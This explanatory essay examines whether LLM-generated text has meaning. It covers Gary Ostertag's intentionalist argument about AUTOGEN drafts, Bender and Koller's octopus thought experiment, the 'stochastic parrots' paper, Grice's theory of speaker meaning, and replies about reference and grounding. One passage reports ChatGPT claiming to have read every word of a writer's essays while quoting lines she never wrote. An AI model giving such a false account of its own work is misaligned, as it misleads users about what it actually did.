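# Gary Ostertag, the octopus test and "stochastic parrots": three arguments about meaning in AI-generated text

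## The three texts and the ideas they rely on

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its output can read like the work of a competent writer. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether that output means anything, as a letter or a road sign does, and about whether the program understands the language it produces. Much of the disagreement depends on an older idea from the philosophy of language, that words have meaning because people use them with the intention of communicating something to somebody. Three texts from 2020 to 2023 rely on versions of this idea to argue that readers give LLMs too much credit.

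The earliest of the three texts is *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a position paper that Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University wrote for a conference of computational linguists. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Bender and Koller objected to the habit, common among researchers and journalists, of saying that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understand" language. They argue that a system cannot learn meaning if its training data consist only of form (the marks, sounds or bytes that can be observed). They illustrate this with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and joins a conversation about things it has never seen.

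A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors widened the criticism to the race to build ever larger models. They traced the growth from BERT in 2019, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to Switch-C in 2021, with 1.57 trillion. They asked how much energy and money this growth required, and whom the biases in the training data would harm. In the only part of the paper that concerns meaning, they argue that readers supply the coherence they find in LLM text, since LLMs produce it without communicative intention, and they call the systems "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by probability).

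Ostertag (2023) applied the argument to academic publishing in *Meaning by Courtesy*, a three-page commentary for the *American Journal of Bioethics*, and in an abstract for a medical informatics conference. He was responding to AUTOGEN, a set of LLMs that a group of researchers had adapted to their own published papers so that the models could help draft new ones. Ostertag argued that such drafts only seem to have content, because no agent with communicative intentions produced them. His abstract cites the 2021 paper and the Paul Grice article that the notion of a communicative intention comes from.

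Gary Ostertag is a philosopher of language with posts at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York and in the medical education department of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. PhilPeople lists his publications, which are mostly about reference, descriptions and reports of belief, but include some recent commentaries for bioethicists on topics such as the word "suffering". He also edited *Meanings and Other Things* (2016), a volume on Stephen Schiffer, who turned Grice's idea into a systematic programme. Reiland recounts in a review of the volume that Schiffer's first book, in 1972, set out to explain linguistic meaning in terms of what speakers mean, and what speakers mean in terms of their intentions, but that his second, in 1987, argued against the programme. Ostertag wrote the volume's introduction, so he knew the case against Grice's theory well when he relied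 on Grice in 2023.

### How developers train an LLM

Developers begin with a very large body of text, which they cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the start of a passage, the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the parameters so that this token would have got a higher probability. It repeats the step across the whole body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible, on average over the passages in the data:

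log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of a passage, and each P is the probability that the model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. If the passage begins "The kettle is on the", a well-trained model gives "stove" a high probability and "Tuesday" a low one. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The formula scores the model's predictions only against text and makes no reference to kettles. Bender and Koller's argument starts from this fact.

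A model at this stage is good at continuing text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which is called supervised or instruction fine-tuning. The model is still learning to predict text, but now it predicts the response from the instruction. AUTOGEN's makers also used fine-tuning, with their own papers as the examples.

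Chatbot developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Training then shifts the LLM towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also lists rewards that a computer can verify without human scoring, which suit tasks like arithmetic.

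These later stages complicate the dispute a little. Bender and Koller aimed their argument at "any system trained only on the task of string prediction". A chatbot that has been through RLHF doesn't fit that description exactly, because its training also drew on people's judgements about which responses were better.

### Grice on what speakers mean

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. But three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even when it is half empty, because the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called this second kind of meaning, which includes the meaning of language, "nonnatural", and he wanted to know what it consists in.

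He built his answer from counterexamples to simpler ones. Meaning something takes more than intending somebody to form a belief. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends the detective to believe that B is the murderer, yet he has told the detective nothing. The speaker must also intend the audience to recognise that intention. Even this is not enough, because Herod openly intends Salome to conclude that John the Baptist is dead when he presents her with John's head, but she is convinced by the head rather than by recognising Herod's intention.

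Grice identified what was missing by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being overfamiliar with Mrs X. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident, so it doesn't matter whether he recognises anyone's intention. But a drawing of the same scene would persuade him of very little unless he thought the person who drew it meant to inform him of something and wasn't just doodling.

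The resulting analysis has three clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends:

1. the utterance to produce some response in an audience, such as a belief or an action;
2. the audience to recognise that intention; and
3. this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding.

The word "reason" in the last clause excludes mere causes. Grice imagines a person who blushes whenever he hears a special grunt and recognises that the grunter wants him to blush. This recognition causes the blush, but blushing isn't under his control and he cannot do it for a reason. Grice concludes that the grunt does not mean anything.

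Suppose Ben is sitting by an open window and Ann says to him, "It's cold in here." She intends Ben to close the window, to see that she wants this, and to close it partly because he sees it. All three clauses hold, so Ann has asked Ben to close the window even though her sentence doesn't mention it. If she had instead secretly turned the heating off so that Ben would get cold and close the window, she would have had only the first intention and would not have meant anything by what she did.

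In a less obvious variant, Ann might want only to tell Ben that the room is cold, and expect his discomfort to prompt him to act. Grice holds that if a speaker expects an effect to follow from the new belief alone, that effect is not part of what the speaker means. In that case Ann meant only that the room was cold, even though she said the same words and hoped for the same result.

None of this requires Ann to rehearse a plan. Grice does not want to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and thinks that explicitly formulated intentions to mean something are rare. People work out one another's intentions from context and ordinary usage. For example, they understand that a man who calls for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. They assume that a speaker intends what people normally intend by those words, unless they have good reason to think otherwise.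 Readers make the same assumption about printed text, and Ostertag worries that they will keep making it about LLM text, where there is no speaker.

### Speaker meaning, conventional meaning and intentionalism

The speaker meaning of Ann's remark is what she meant on this occasion, that Ben should close the window. The conventional meaning of "It's cold in here" is what the sentence means in English, whoever says it. Bender and Koller also call this standing meaning, and describe it as what stays constant across all the contexts in which people might use an expression. A winemaker showing off a cellar could say the same sentence as a boast. Youssef, Stein and colleagues (2023) make the point in *The Importance of Understanding Language in Large Language Models* with "Do you know what time it is?", which can be a request for the time, a complaint to a partner who is slow to get dressed, or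 a literal question in a test of someone's cognition.

The conventional meaning of Ann's sentence does not settle which place "here" picks out or how low a temperature counts as cold, so it does not by itself yield a claim that is true or false. Ambiguous words raise the same difficulty. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", which might be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They hold that the speaker's intention decides which. If Sita says this sentence because she believes she sees the animal, while everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, most people would judge that she has said something false. This is a strong reason to think that intentions help determine what a speaker says with a sentence on a particular occasion, but it leaves open whether they are needed when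 the sentence has only one plausible reading.

Grice thought the dependence went deeper than this. Intentionalism, the view that descends from him, holds that linguistic meaning rests on speakers' communicative intentions. On his account, "snow is white" means that snow is white because people who utter the sentence standardly intend to communicate that. This order can seem backwards, since Ann relies on the English meaning of her words to make herself understood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives the usual reply that an established meaning helps the audience work out what a speaker means, but the speaker's intention determines what she means.

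Intentionalism of this kind ties the meanings of a language to the intentions of its speakers taken together. A further claim is that each particular string of words needs its own intention behind it. Grice came close to making this claim when he wrote that "x meant something" is roughly equivalent to "somebody meant something by x", but he immediately noticed an awkward case. A traffic light that changes to red means that the traffic is to stop, yet it would be odd to say that anybody, such as the town corporation, meant this by that particular change. Grice thought that there was still "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions", but he did not say what sort. So from the beginning, the theory did not fully explain how an automatic device can produce meaningful signals.

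Critics have also challenged the first clause as Grice worded it, using examples collected in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A pupil who tells the teacher that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815 is not trying to give the teacher a new belief. A station announcer may not care whether anyone believes that the London train leaves at four. Yet both mean something. The examples are less of a problem for the general idea, because the pupil and the announcer are still people who know what their words are for. Other philosophers reject that idea too, and explain meaning by the function of expressions or by the social norms that govern their use. If they are right, the absence of a communicative intention does not show that a text is meaningless.

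### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Does the text mean something? Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, treat this as a question about the language alone. They ask whether the string is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and so expresses a truth.

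They set aside the harder question of whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital. That is a question about speaker meaning, and on Grice's account the answer depends on whether the system has intentions of the kind that Ann had. Deciding whether the words have meaning does not automatically settle whether the system means something by them. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, even if an LLM can refer to things, it does not follow that it intends to assert, persuade or deceive.

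Whether the system understands language depends heavily on the definition of understanding, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses. Bender and Koller choose a demanding definition, on which understanding an expression means working out the communicative intention behind it. In this sense, Ben understands Ann when he realises that she wants the window closed. A looser definition might require only that he know what the English sentence means, or that he reliably do something sensible when he hears it.

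The answers can differ for people too. A woman who mutters "It's cold in here" in her sleep means nothing by it, although she understands English and most listeners would say she had produced a meaningful English sentence. Another woman, asked how she is feeling, takes a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag, and means that she is unwell without using any words. An argument that uses the answer to one of these questions to answer another therefore needs a premise connecting them. Ostertag needs one to get from the claim that an LLM has no communicative intentions to the claim that its text has no content.

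## Ostertag's argument that generated text has no meaning of its own

In 2023, the bioethicists Porsdam Mann and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to make four models called AUTOGEN ("AI Unique Tailored Output GENerators"). Given the title and abstract of a real or hypothetical paper, each model drafted an introduction. In their later reply to critics, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, they report that they judged the drafts informally and found them better than plain GPT-3's. They thought scholars could use such models to improve their prose and come up with ideas.

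Ostertag argues in his abstract that these claims "cannot be correct". He is not complaining about quality, since he grants that the sample texts appear coherent and may seem to contain new ideas. His argument is roughly this:

1. To interpret a text, in the ordinary sense, is to work out what its producer intended to communicate.
2. An LLM has no communicative intentions.
3. So ordinary interpretation does not apply to text that an LLM produces.
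4. Coherence depends on interpretation, so the ordinary notion of coherence does not apply either.
5. Any coherence or novelty that readers find in the text is therefore "in the eye of the beholder", a phrase he takes from Bender and her co-authors.

An example shows how coherence and interpretation are linked. Suppose a reader finds on page two of a bioethics paper that consent requires understanding, and on page six that a patient with severe dementia consented to a trial. A charitable reader assumes that the writer had a way to reconcile the two, perhaps a weaker sense of "consented", and looks for it. This makes sense only if the writer had something in mind. Ostertag would say that if an LLM drafted the paper, any reconciliation the reader finds is the reader's own invention.

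That seems right for this kind of coherence, but other kinds depend less on the writer. A draft that says "all the patients consented" and later "two of the patients did not consent" looks inconsistent no matter who wrote it, because of what the English words mean. So Ostertag's conclusion requires that LLM text lack conventional meaning as well as speaker meaning.

Ostertag argues that readers assume by default that somebody wrote a text in good faith, so they take what it says to be true and expect it to be consistent. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, he connects this trust with readers' limited time and the presumed competence of authors and editors. When the text comes from an LLM, the same trust leads readers to overlook falsehoods and inconsistencies, so he thinks that using LLMs to write articles for scientific journals "should raise alarms".

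Most of this worry does not depend on his theory of meaning. It also fits the theory awkwardly, because a text without content cannot be false. Stone and Stojnić make this point about critics of chatbots in general. They describe a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays. It replied that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines that she had never written. Anyone who calls this a fabrication is treating the output as a claim about what her essays contain. Ostertag could answer that only the belief the reader forms is false. But then he has to explain why almost every reader of English would form the same false belief from the same sentence, and the obvious explanation is that the sentence has a conventional meaning.

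### The automatic email

Ostertag accepts that an automatic email acknowledging receipt of a message is meaningful, even if nobody is present when it is sent. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, his reason is that the email can be traced to the psychological state of a language speaker with communicative intentions. Somebody wrote "Thank you for your message" in advance to let senders know that their messages had arrived. As they quote him, "nothing analogous happens in LLMs", so LLM text isn't meaningful "in the way that humanly-produced inscriptions and utterances are meaningful".

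They add further examples, such as automated traffic reports, parcel alerts and software that writes up medical results, which also fit Ostertag's explanation fairly well. According to Stone and Stojnić, engineers who build a traditional program to turn weather data into a written forecast decide what information the text should convey and which words to use. Nobody does this for a chatbot, which usually has no fixed body of data to put into words and no grammar that pairs expressions with what they represent. So Ostertag has found a real difference between an LLM and an email system.

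But the concession also weakens his first premise. Once he allows that the relevant intention can belong to someone far away who has never heard of the recipient, he needs to explain why the intentions of the people who wrote an LLM's training data, designed the model or edited its output are too remote to count.

### Three replies from AUTOGEN's makers

The first reply disputes the first premise by arguing that meaning does not always depend on a speaker's intention. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that a text can have a literal meaning besides the one its writer intended. Young children say meaningful things without consciously intending to convey meaning. Courts read treaties in light of ordinary usage and later practice, so a treaty's meaning can change while its drafters' intentions stay the same.

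These examples do not yet show that a text can be meaningful when nobody intended to communicate anything by it. Grice did not require conscious intentions, so the example of the children is consistent with his view. The treaty shows that a text's meaning can differ from what its authors intended, but its authors still intended to communicate something.

Their second reply is that LLMs learn from huge amounts of text, much of it written by people who had communicative intentions, and so contain a form of linguistic knowledge. This responds to the claim that "nothing analogous happens in LLMs", but it doesn't refute the second premise, since a system could know a great deal about how people use words and still intend nothing. It does suggest that LLM text might have derived meaning, inherited from the people who wrote the training data, and several philosophers have since developed this idea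 in detail.

They consider the third reply the most important. They never proposed publishing raw output. A human editor checks and corrects the draft and takes responsibility for it, which "infuses the text with the editor's own communicative intent" even if the editor changes nothing. Here they dispute none of Ostertag's premises, only whether they apply to the published article. Their own text includes an example, a paragraph summarising one of the other commentaries that was written by Claude 2, an Anthropic model. They told readers this a few paragraphs later, and they vouched for the summary as a "relatively comprehensive and fair overview".

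That is a good answer to the worry about journals if editors do the checking, but Ostertag is worried about readers and editors who don't. It is a less complete defence of the claim that the generated paragraph has meaning, because whoever judged the paragraph fair had to compare it with the commentary. Either the paragraph already had a meaning for them to check, or they read one into it and then endorsed their own reading. Ostertag can accept the second description.

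### Does each text need an intention behind it?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who thank Ostertag for discussion, have since defended the first premise much more fully. They start with ambiguous words like "bat", then argue that even an unambiguous string of letters has no meaning by itself, because infinitely many possible languages could give it one. Conventions determine what the string means in English, but something must also determine that it is English. "There is something in the boot" is likely to be about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada, and they hold that the speaker's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. But she cannot say it to Canadians in Toronto and mean the back of her car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

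The intentions they require are modest. A speaker has one if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", even if she never decided to follow the conventions of English. They argue that LLMs lack even these intentions, partly because an LLM encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the passage is about caves or cricket.

This is true only of the first stage of processing. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the networks behind current LLMs then recompute each word's vector from the words around it, so "racket" ends up with one kind of vector near "tennis" and another near "din". Stone and Stojnić also cite evidence that models encode fine-grained word senses. The model therefore has the information that distinguishes the two senses, though whether such an internal state could ever amount to an intention is a separate question.

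If LLM text is meaningless, its usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare it with an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by will read the trail automatically, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the meaning it gets this way "ersatz meaning", which is close to Ostertag's meaning by courtesy. When an LLM answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers take "bats" to mean the animals because that reading is relevant and likely to teach them something. This explains well enough how readers choose an interpretation. But the ant comparison leaves out what makes LLM text worth reading, because an LLM's answers depend systematically on how people have used the words, whereas an ant's trail would spell out a true answer only by luck.

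Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise for people as well as machines. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. She has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child, saying "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions, and it would be bizarre to reply that the message had no meaning.

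On their account, whether someone has produced a word depends on the process that selected it. A speaker has produced the English word "rats" if the item she selected from her mental vocabulary goes back, through a chain of other speakers, to the coining of that word. Waves that happen to trace letters in sand don't select anything. An LLM does select such items, they argue, because its training built them up from text that people wrote. They compare an LLM with a chess program, which makes real and sometimes creative moves without intending to follow the rules.

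The slips show that a sentence can mean something its speaker did not intend. An intentionalist can still say that the quiz contestant and the doctor both intended to say something in English. The sleeping woman who mutters "It's cold in here" is a harder case, because she has no communicative intention. The intentionalist's best reply is probably that her words come from habits she formed by talking to people while awake. An LLM's habits also come from people talking to one another, but the LLM was not one of those people. So it matters a lot whether a text can get its meaning from other people's intentions.

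### Inheriting the reference of a name

Philosophers have examined this most closely for names. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch (2025) imagines Martha, who has been out of touch with the world for years. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but when she asks who he is, she is still asking about Obama. On Saul Kripke's account, which Koch adopts, Martha can refer to Obama because somebody once gave him the name and a chain of speakers passed it on to her. She does not need to have met him or be able to describe him.

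An LLM could join such a chain through its training data. But Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she got it from. He wanted to exclude cases like someone hearing "Napoleon" and deciding to give the name to a pet aardvark. Koch assumes that LLMs have no intentions. In a second paper, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, he argues that they don't need any here, because the purpose of the requirement is to secure continuity with earlier uses. People are free to start a new use, so continuity depends on what they intend. Developers build LLMs to continue the uses in the training data, so the design secures continuity without intentions.

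Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) had already suggested a simpler version, in which a word's causal history may be enough for it to refer. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replied that history alone cannot explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water that people have talked about also contained oxygen, so both substances have the same place in the word's history, and something else must single out H₂O. He notes that on Kripke's picture, referential intentions are an essential part of what makes a name refer.

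This is a strong objection to the view that history alone fixes reference. It is less damaging to Koch, who claims only that an LLM can inherit a reference to H₂O that people established long before anyone trained an LLM. Ostertag also states his position more cautiously than in 2023. He accepts that LLM text could in principle refer if LLMs could have referential intentions, or if speakers need not defer to the usage of others, but he doubts that either condition holds.

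Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch's conclusion but finds his argument for it needlessly controversial. The argument covers names and words for kinds of thing, but is of little help with "and", "every" or "might". Green relies instead on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as parts of a grammatical structure. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, and it will still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settles in the same pattern contains no words, since grammar had no influence on where it fell. Grammar does influence what LLMs produce, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. He also objects to the inference, which he finds in the stochastic parrots paper, that text produced without communicative intent has no linguistic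 meaning. The objection applies equally to Ostertag unless he can defend his first premise independently.

Koch replies that phatic acts need intentions too. If a competent speaker coughs and the noise happens to sound just like "go", she hasn't said "go". This example is less decisive than Koch suggests, because the speaker's knowledge of grammar and vocabulary played no part in the cough either, and Green could say that this is why the cough was not a word. The sleep-talker is a better test of the two explanations, because her knowledge of English shaped what she said but her intentions did not. Most people would say that she uttered words.

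Koch thinks that chains of communication connect ChatGPT to the bearers of names. Wheeler denies this in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?: Design Intention and Derivative Reference in Large Language Models*. He appeals instead to people's intentions, including standing intentions that a community shares and that secure reference even when no individual is thinking about them. His account keeps a relaxed form of Ostertag's first premise and treats an LLM rather like the email system. However, the person who set up the email chose its words. Stone and Stojnić object that engineers design chatbots without designing the form and content of the output. A general intention that the system should produce English might explain why its words are English words, but not what "she" refers to in a particular sentence.

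Pronouns are a problem for anyone who thinks that LLM text can be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." If an LLM produced this, they say, nothing would settle who was wearing whose glasses. Stone and Stojnić answer that rules of English settle such matters more often than people think. Listeners find it odd to hear "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", even though only one woman has been mentioned, because the parallel between the clauses makes "her" refer to Reagan. Such rules probably don't settle every case, but where they fail, the LLM's sentence only has an unclear pronoun, which falls far short of Ostertag's conclusion that generated text has no meaning of its own.

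### A new proof that a machine can check

Ostertag's claim about novelty was easier to defend when the texts were introductions drafted by GPT-3. It is hard to prove that an idea in bioethics is new and sound, and a generous reader may well read merit into the text. A mathematical proof is a better test because its correctness can be checked.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables satisfies all its clauses, each with at most three parts. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The conjecture was that no method can do fundamentally better, so the worst-case time always grows at least as fast as 2 to the power δn, for some fixed δ greater than zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work released on October 26, 2026, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key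 tenet of computer science*. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reported that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found with no human input.

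The program that checks a Lean proof applies fixed rules and cannot fill a gap by guessing what the writer meant, as a charitable reader of English might. So the proof's coherence does not come from its readers. Its novelty doesn't either, since the result overturned a hypothesis that, as Fortnow notes, many other results had assumed. If Ostertag's argument were sound as it stands, it would apply to this proof too, because it rests on the absence of communicative intentions and not on the quality of the text.

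The intentionalist's best answer is that people fixed the meaning of the proof language. Lean's developers set its rules, and people decided which definitions would stand for formulas, algorithms and running times. The checker tests only whether a string follows the rules, and would accept the same string from an ant. Someone still has to read the theorem's statement to see that it is about 3-SAT. On this view, the proof is like the automatic email in that its meaning comes from people.

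This is a good answer, and probably a correct account of how Lean gets its meaning. But whoever wrote the email had that message in mind, while nobody who fixed the meaning of Lean had this proof in mind. If rules people set up in advance can give definite content to a string nobody intended, then a text can have content without a producer who intends it, and its novelty does not depend solely on the reader. Ostertag could keep the weaker claim that the text owes its meaning to people.

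He could also reply that English is not much like Lean, because its rules leave more open. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that this is where intentions become necessary. An argument about dignity at the end of life, of the sort an AUTOGEN might draft, leaves much more open than "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which leaves very little, and no program can alert readers when they have supplied a missing step in the argument themselves.

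## The octopus and stochastic parrots papers

Ostertag's argument is about how a text is produced. Bender and Koller ask an earlier question, whether a system could learn what words mean from training data that contained only text. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, their paper followed a long argument on Twitter in 2018. People in that argument often used "meaning" in different senses, so Bender and Koller began with definitions.

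### Form, meaning and understanding

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents people might have. M contains the pairs (e, i) for which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding, on this account, is recovering i from e. M pairs "It's cold in here" with both Ann's wish that Ben close the window and the winemaker's wish to boast about the cellar, so the expression alone does not determine the intent.

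A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s. They leave open what conventional meanings are but require them to have an interpretation, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. In their account, Ben first recovers s from Ann's words, then uses what he knows about her and the room to guess i.

Both relations connect language to something outside it. For Bender and Koller, this can be a physical object, but also a bank account, a file system or a purely hypothetical world. A diagram of a sentence's grammar would not count as its meaning, because it only relates words to more symbols.

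They argue that if the training data are only form, there is "not sufficient signal" to learn either M or C. Because it covers C, this thesis is stronger than the claim that a text-only system cannot tell what a particular speaker means. It implies that such a system would not even know what "coconut" means in English.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the undersea cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

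While A sends small talk, O may well pass for B, because such messages mostly serve a social purpose and his replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he can't follow the instructions. He has noticed that A uses these words in much the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B tended to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A might accept this reply, but Bender and Koller say that its meaning would come entirely from A. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what to suggest, and A would discover the deception if A survived.

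O has two handicaps in the bear scene. He has never seen a stick, and he has presumably never come across any text about fighting off animals. If A and B had spent years telegraphing survival manuals to each other, O could have passed on good advice without knowing what a bear looks like. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O does not have to memorise them all, because he can also generalise from one word to another, which is how people cope with sentences they have never heard.

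Bender and Koller mention a better test in passing, which is to put several objects in front of O, the octopus, and ask him to pick out the coconut. More text would not obviously help him do that.

### Swapping what two words refer to

Suppose that A and B call coconuts "blicks" and mangos "daxes", and that O has seen only these messages:

- "I ate a blick and a dax."
- "Blicks grow on trees."
- "Daxes grow on trees."

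Suppose instead that "blick" means mango and "dax" means coconut. A and B could have sent the same messages, and all of them would still be true. In the first case C contains the pairs (blick, coconut) and (dax, mango), and in the second it contains (blick, mango) and (dax, coconut). Training scores a model only on how well it predicts the messages. Because the messages are identical, training produces the same model in both cases. If someone shows this model the two fruits and asks which is a blick, it can do no better than chance.

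A fourth message, "Blicks are hard and daxes are soft", would settle the matter for anyone who knew what "hard" meant. O does not know, and if "hard" and "soft" have also swapped meanings, the message is still true. But with every new message, more words have to swap meanings together to keep the text true, and it is much less clear that any such swap would work for a whole language.

Bender and Koller's own examples make a similar point. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, so they test the model by asking it to run a program. In the English version, the system gets a large body of text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. It then has to say how many dogs in a new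 photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests seem unfair, and their point is that the training data lack what the system would need to pass.

### What could supply the missing signal

Bender and Koller leave open the possibility that machines could learn meaning. Photographs paired with text could supply some of what text alone lacks, as could records of interaction, such as where a listener looked on hearing a word. Reading-comprehension datasets also go beyond form, because people have labelled how one piece of text relates to another.

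Unit tests are a harder case for Bender and Koller. Programmers write these short pieces of code to check, for example, that a function called add returns 8 when given 3 and 5, and GitHub is full of them. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some of the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary. A system that predicts text has to predict the 8, and over many programs it will do this more reliably if it computes the sum, even if it wasn't designed to recognise unit tests. Much ordinary text, such as a textbook with worked answers, works the same way. So text alone contains more information about meaning than their thesis suggests.

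They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from recordings. This is good evidence that children need other people to learn a language. But television supplies pictures along with speech, and Bender and Koller think pictures would help a machine. Children and machines evidently differ in what they can learn from, so the children's failure is weak evidence of what a machine could learn from far more text than anyone could read.

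### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus test assumes that reference determines meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though none exist. Most people know what a postage stamp is, but nobody has considered everything that could be one. A country might make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. These all share a role, which is roughly that people pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a term's meaning depends mainly on how the concept relates to others, like "payment" and "letter".

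A system could learn such relations from text because human concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. On their view, O does know part of what "coconut" means, but not other parts, such as what coconuts look like.

The accordion objection is weaker than it seems, because Bender and Koller allow for hypothetical worlds. The postage stamp objection is stronger, because someone who knows a stamp's role could recognise a kind of stamp that nobody has made yet. But "blick" and "dax" have the same role in O's three messages, even though A and B mean different things by them. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

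Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "meaning". Bender and Koller conclude that language models learn "some reflection of meaning", while Piantadosi and Hill conclude that they learn some aspects of meaning. The substantive difference is that Piantadosi and Hill think nobody can tell what a system means by its words from its training data alone, and that researchers have to look at how its internal states relate to one another. Several groups have since done this.

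### Matching words to pictures

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four LLMs rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used, such as how exciting a flower is or how much one experiences it by smell. They then tested whether each model's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings less than people's ratings agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales like excitement, 4 of 24 on sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on scales for bodily movement. Models also trained on images did better on visual scales. The four models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but the pattern is what one would expect if text conveys some parts of a concept much better than others.

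Other researchers compare the vectors inside a language model with those inside a vision model trained only on images. They take a set of captioned photographs and find the ten that the vision model places closest to a given photograph. Then they find the ten captions that the language model places closest to that photograph's caption, and count how many belong to the ten photographs already found. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, got an average overlap of 13.5% with 1,024 photographs, against about 1% by chance. With 15 million photographs, the overlap fell to 0.8%. In a collection that large, the vision model's closest matches for a photograph of a car can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's closest matches for the caption are about the same make of car. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details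 differently.

Poor captions were part of the difficulty. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) used detailed captions and measured overlaps above 30%, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. Language models that did better on a test of general knowledge also tended to match the vision model more closely (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models).

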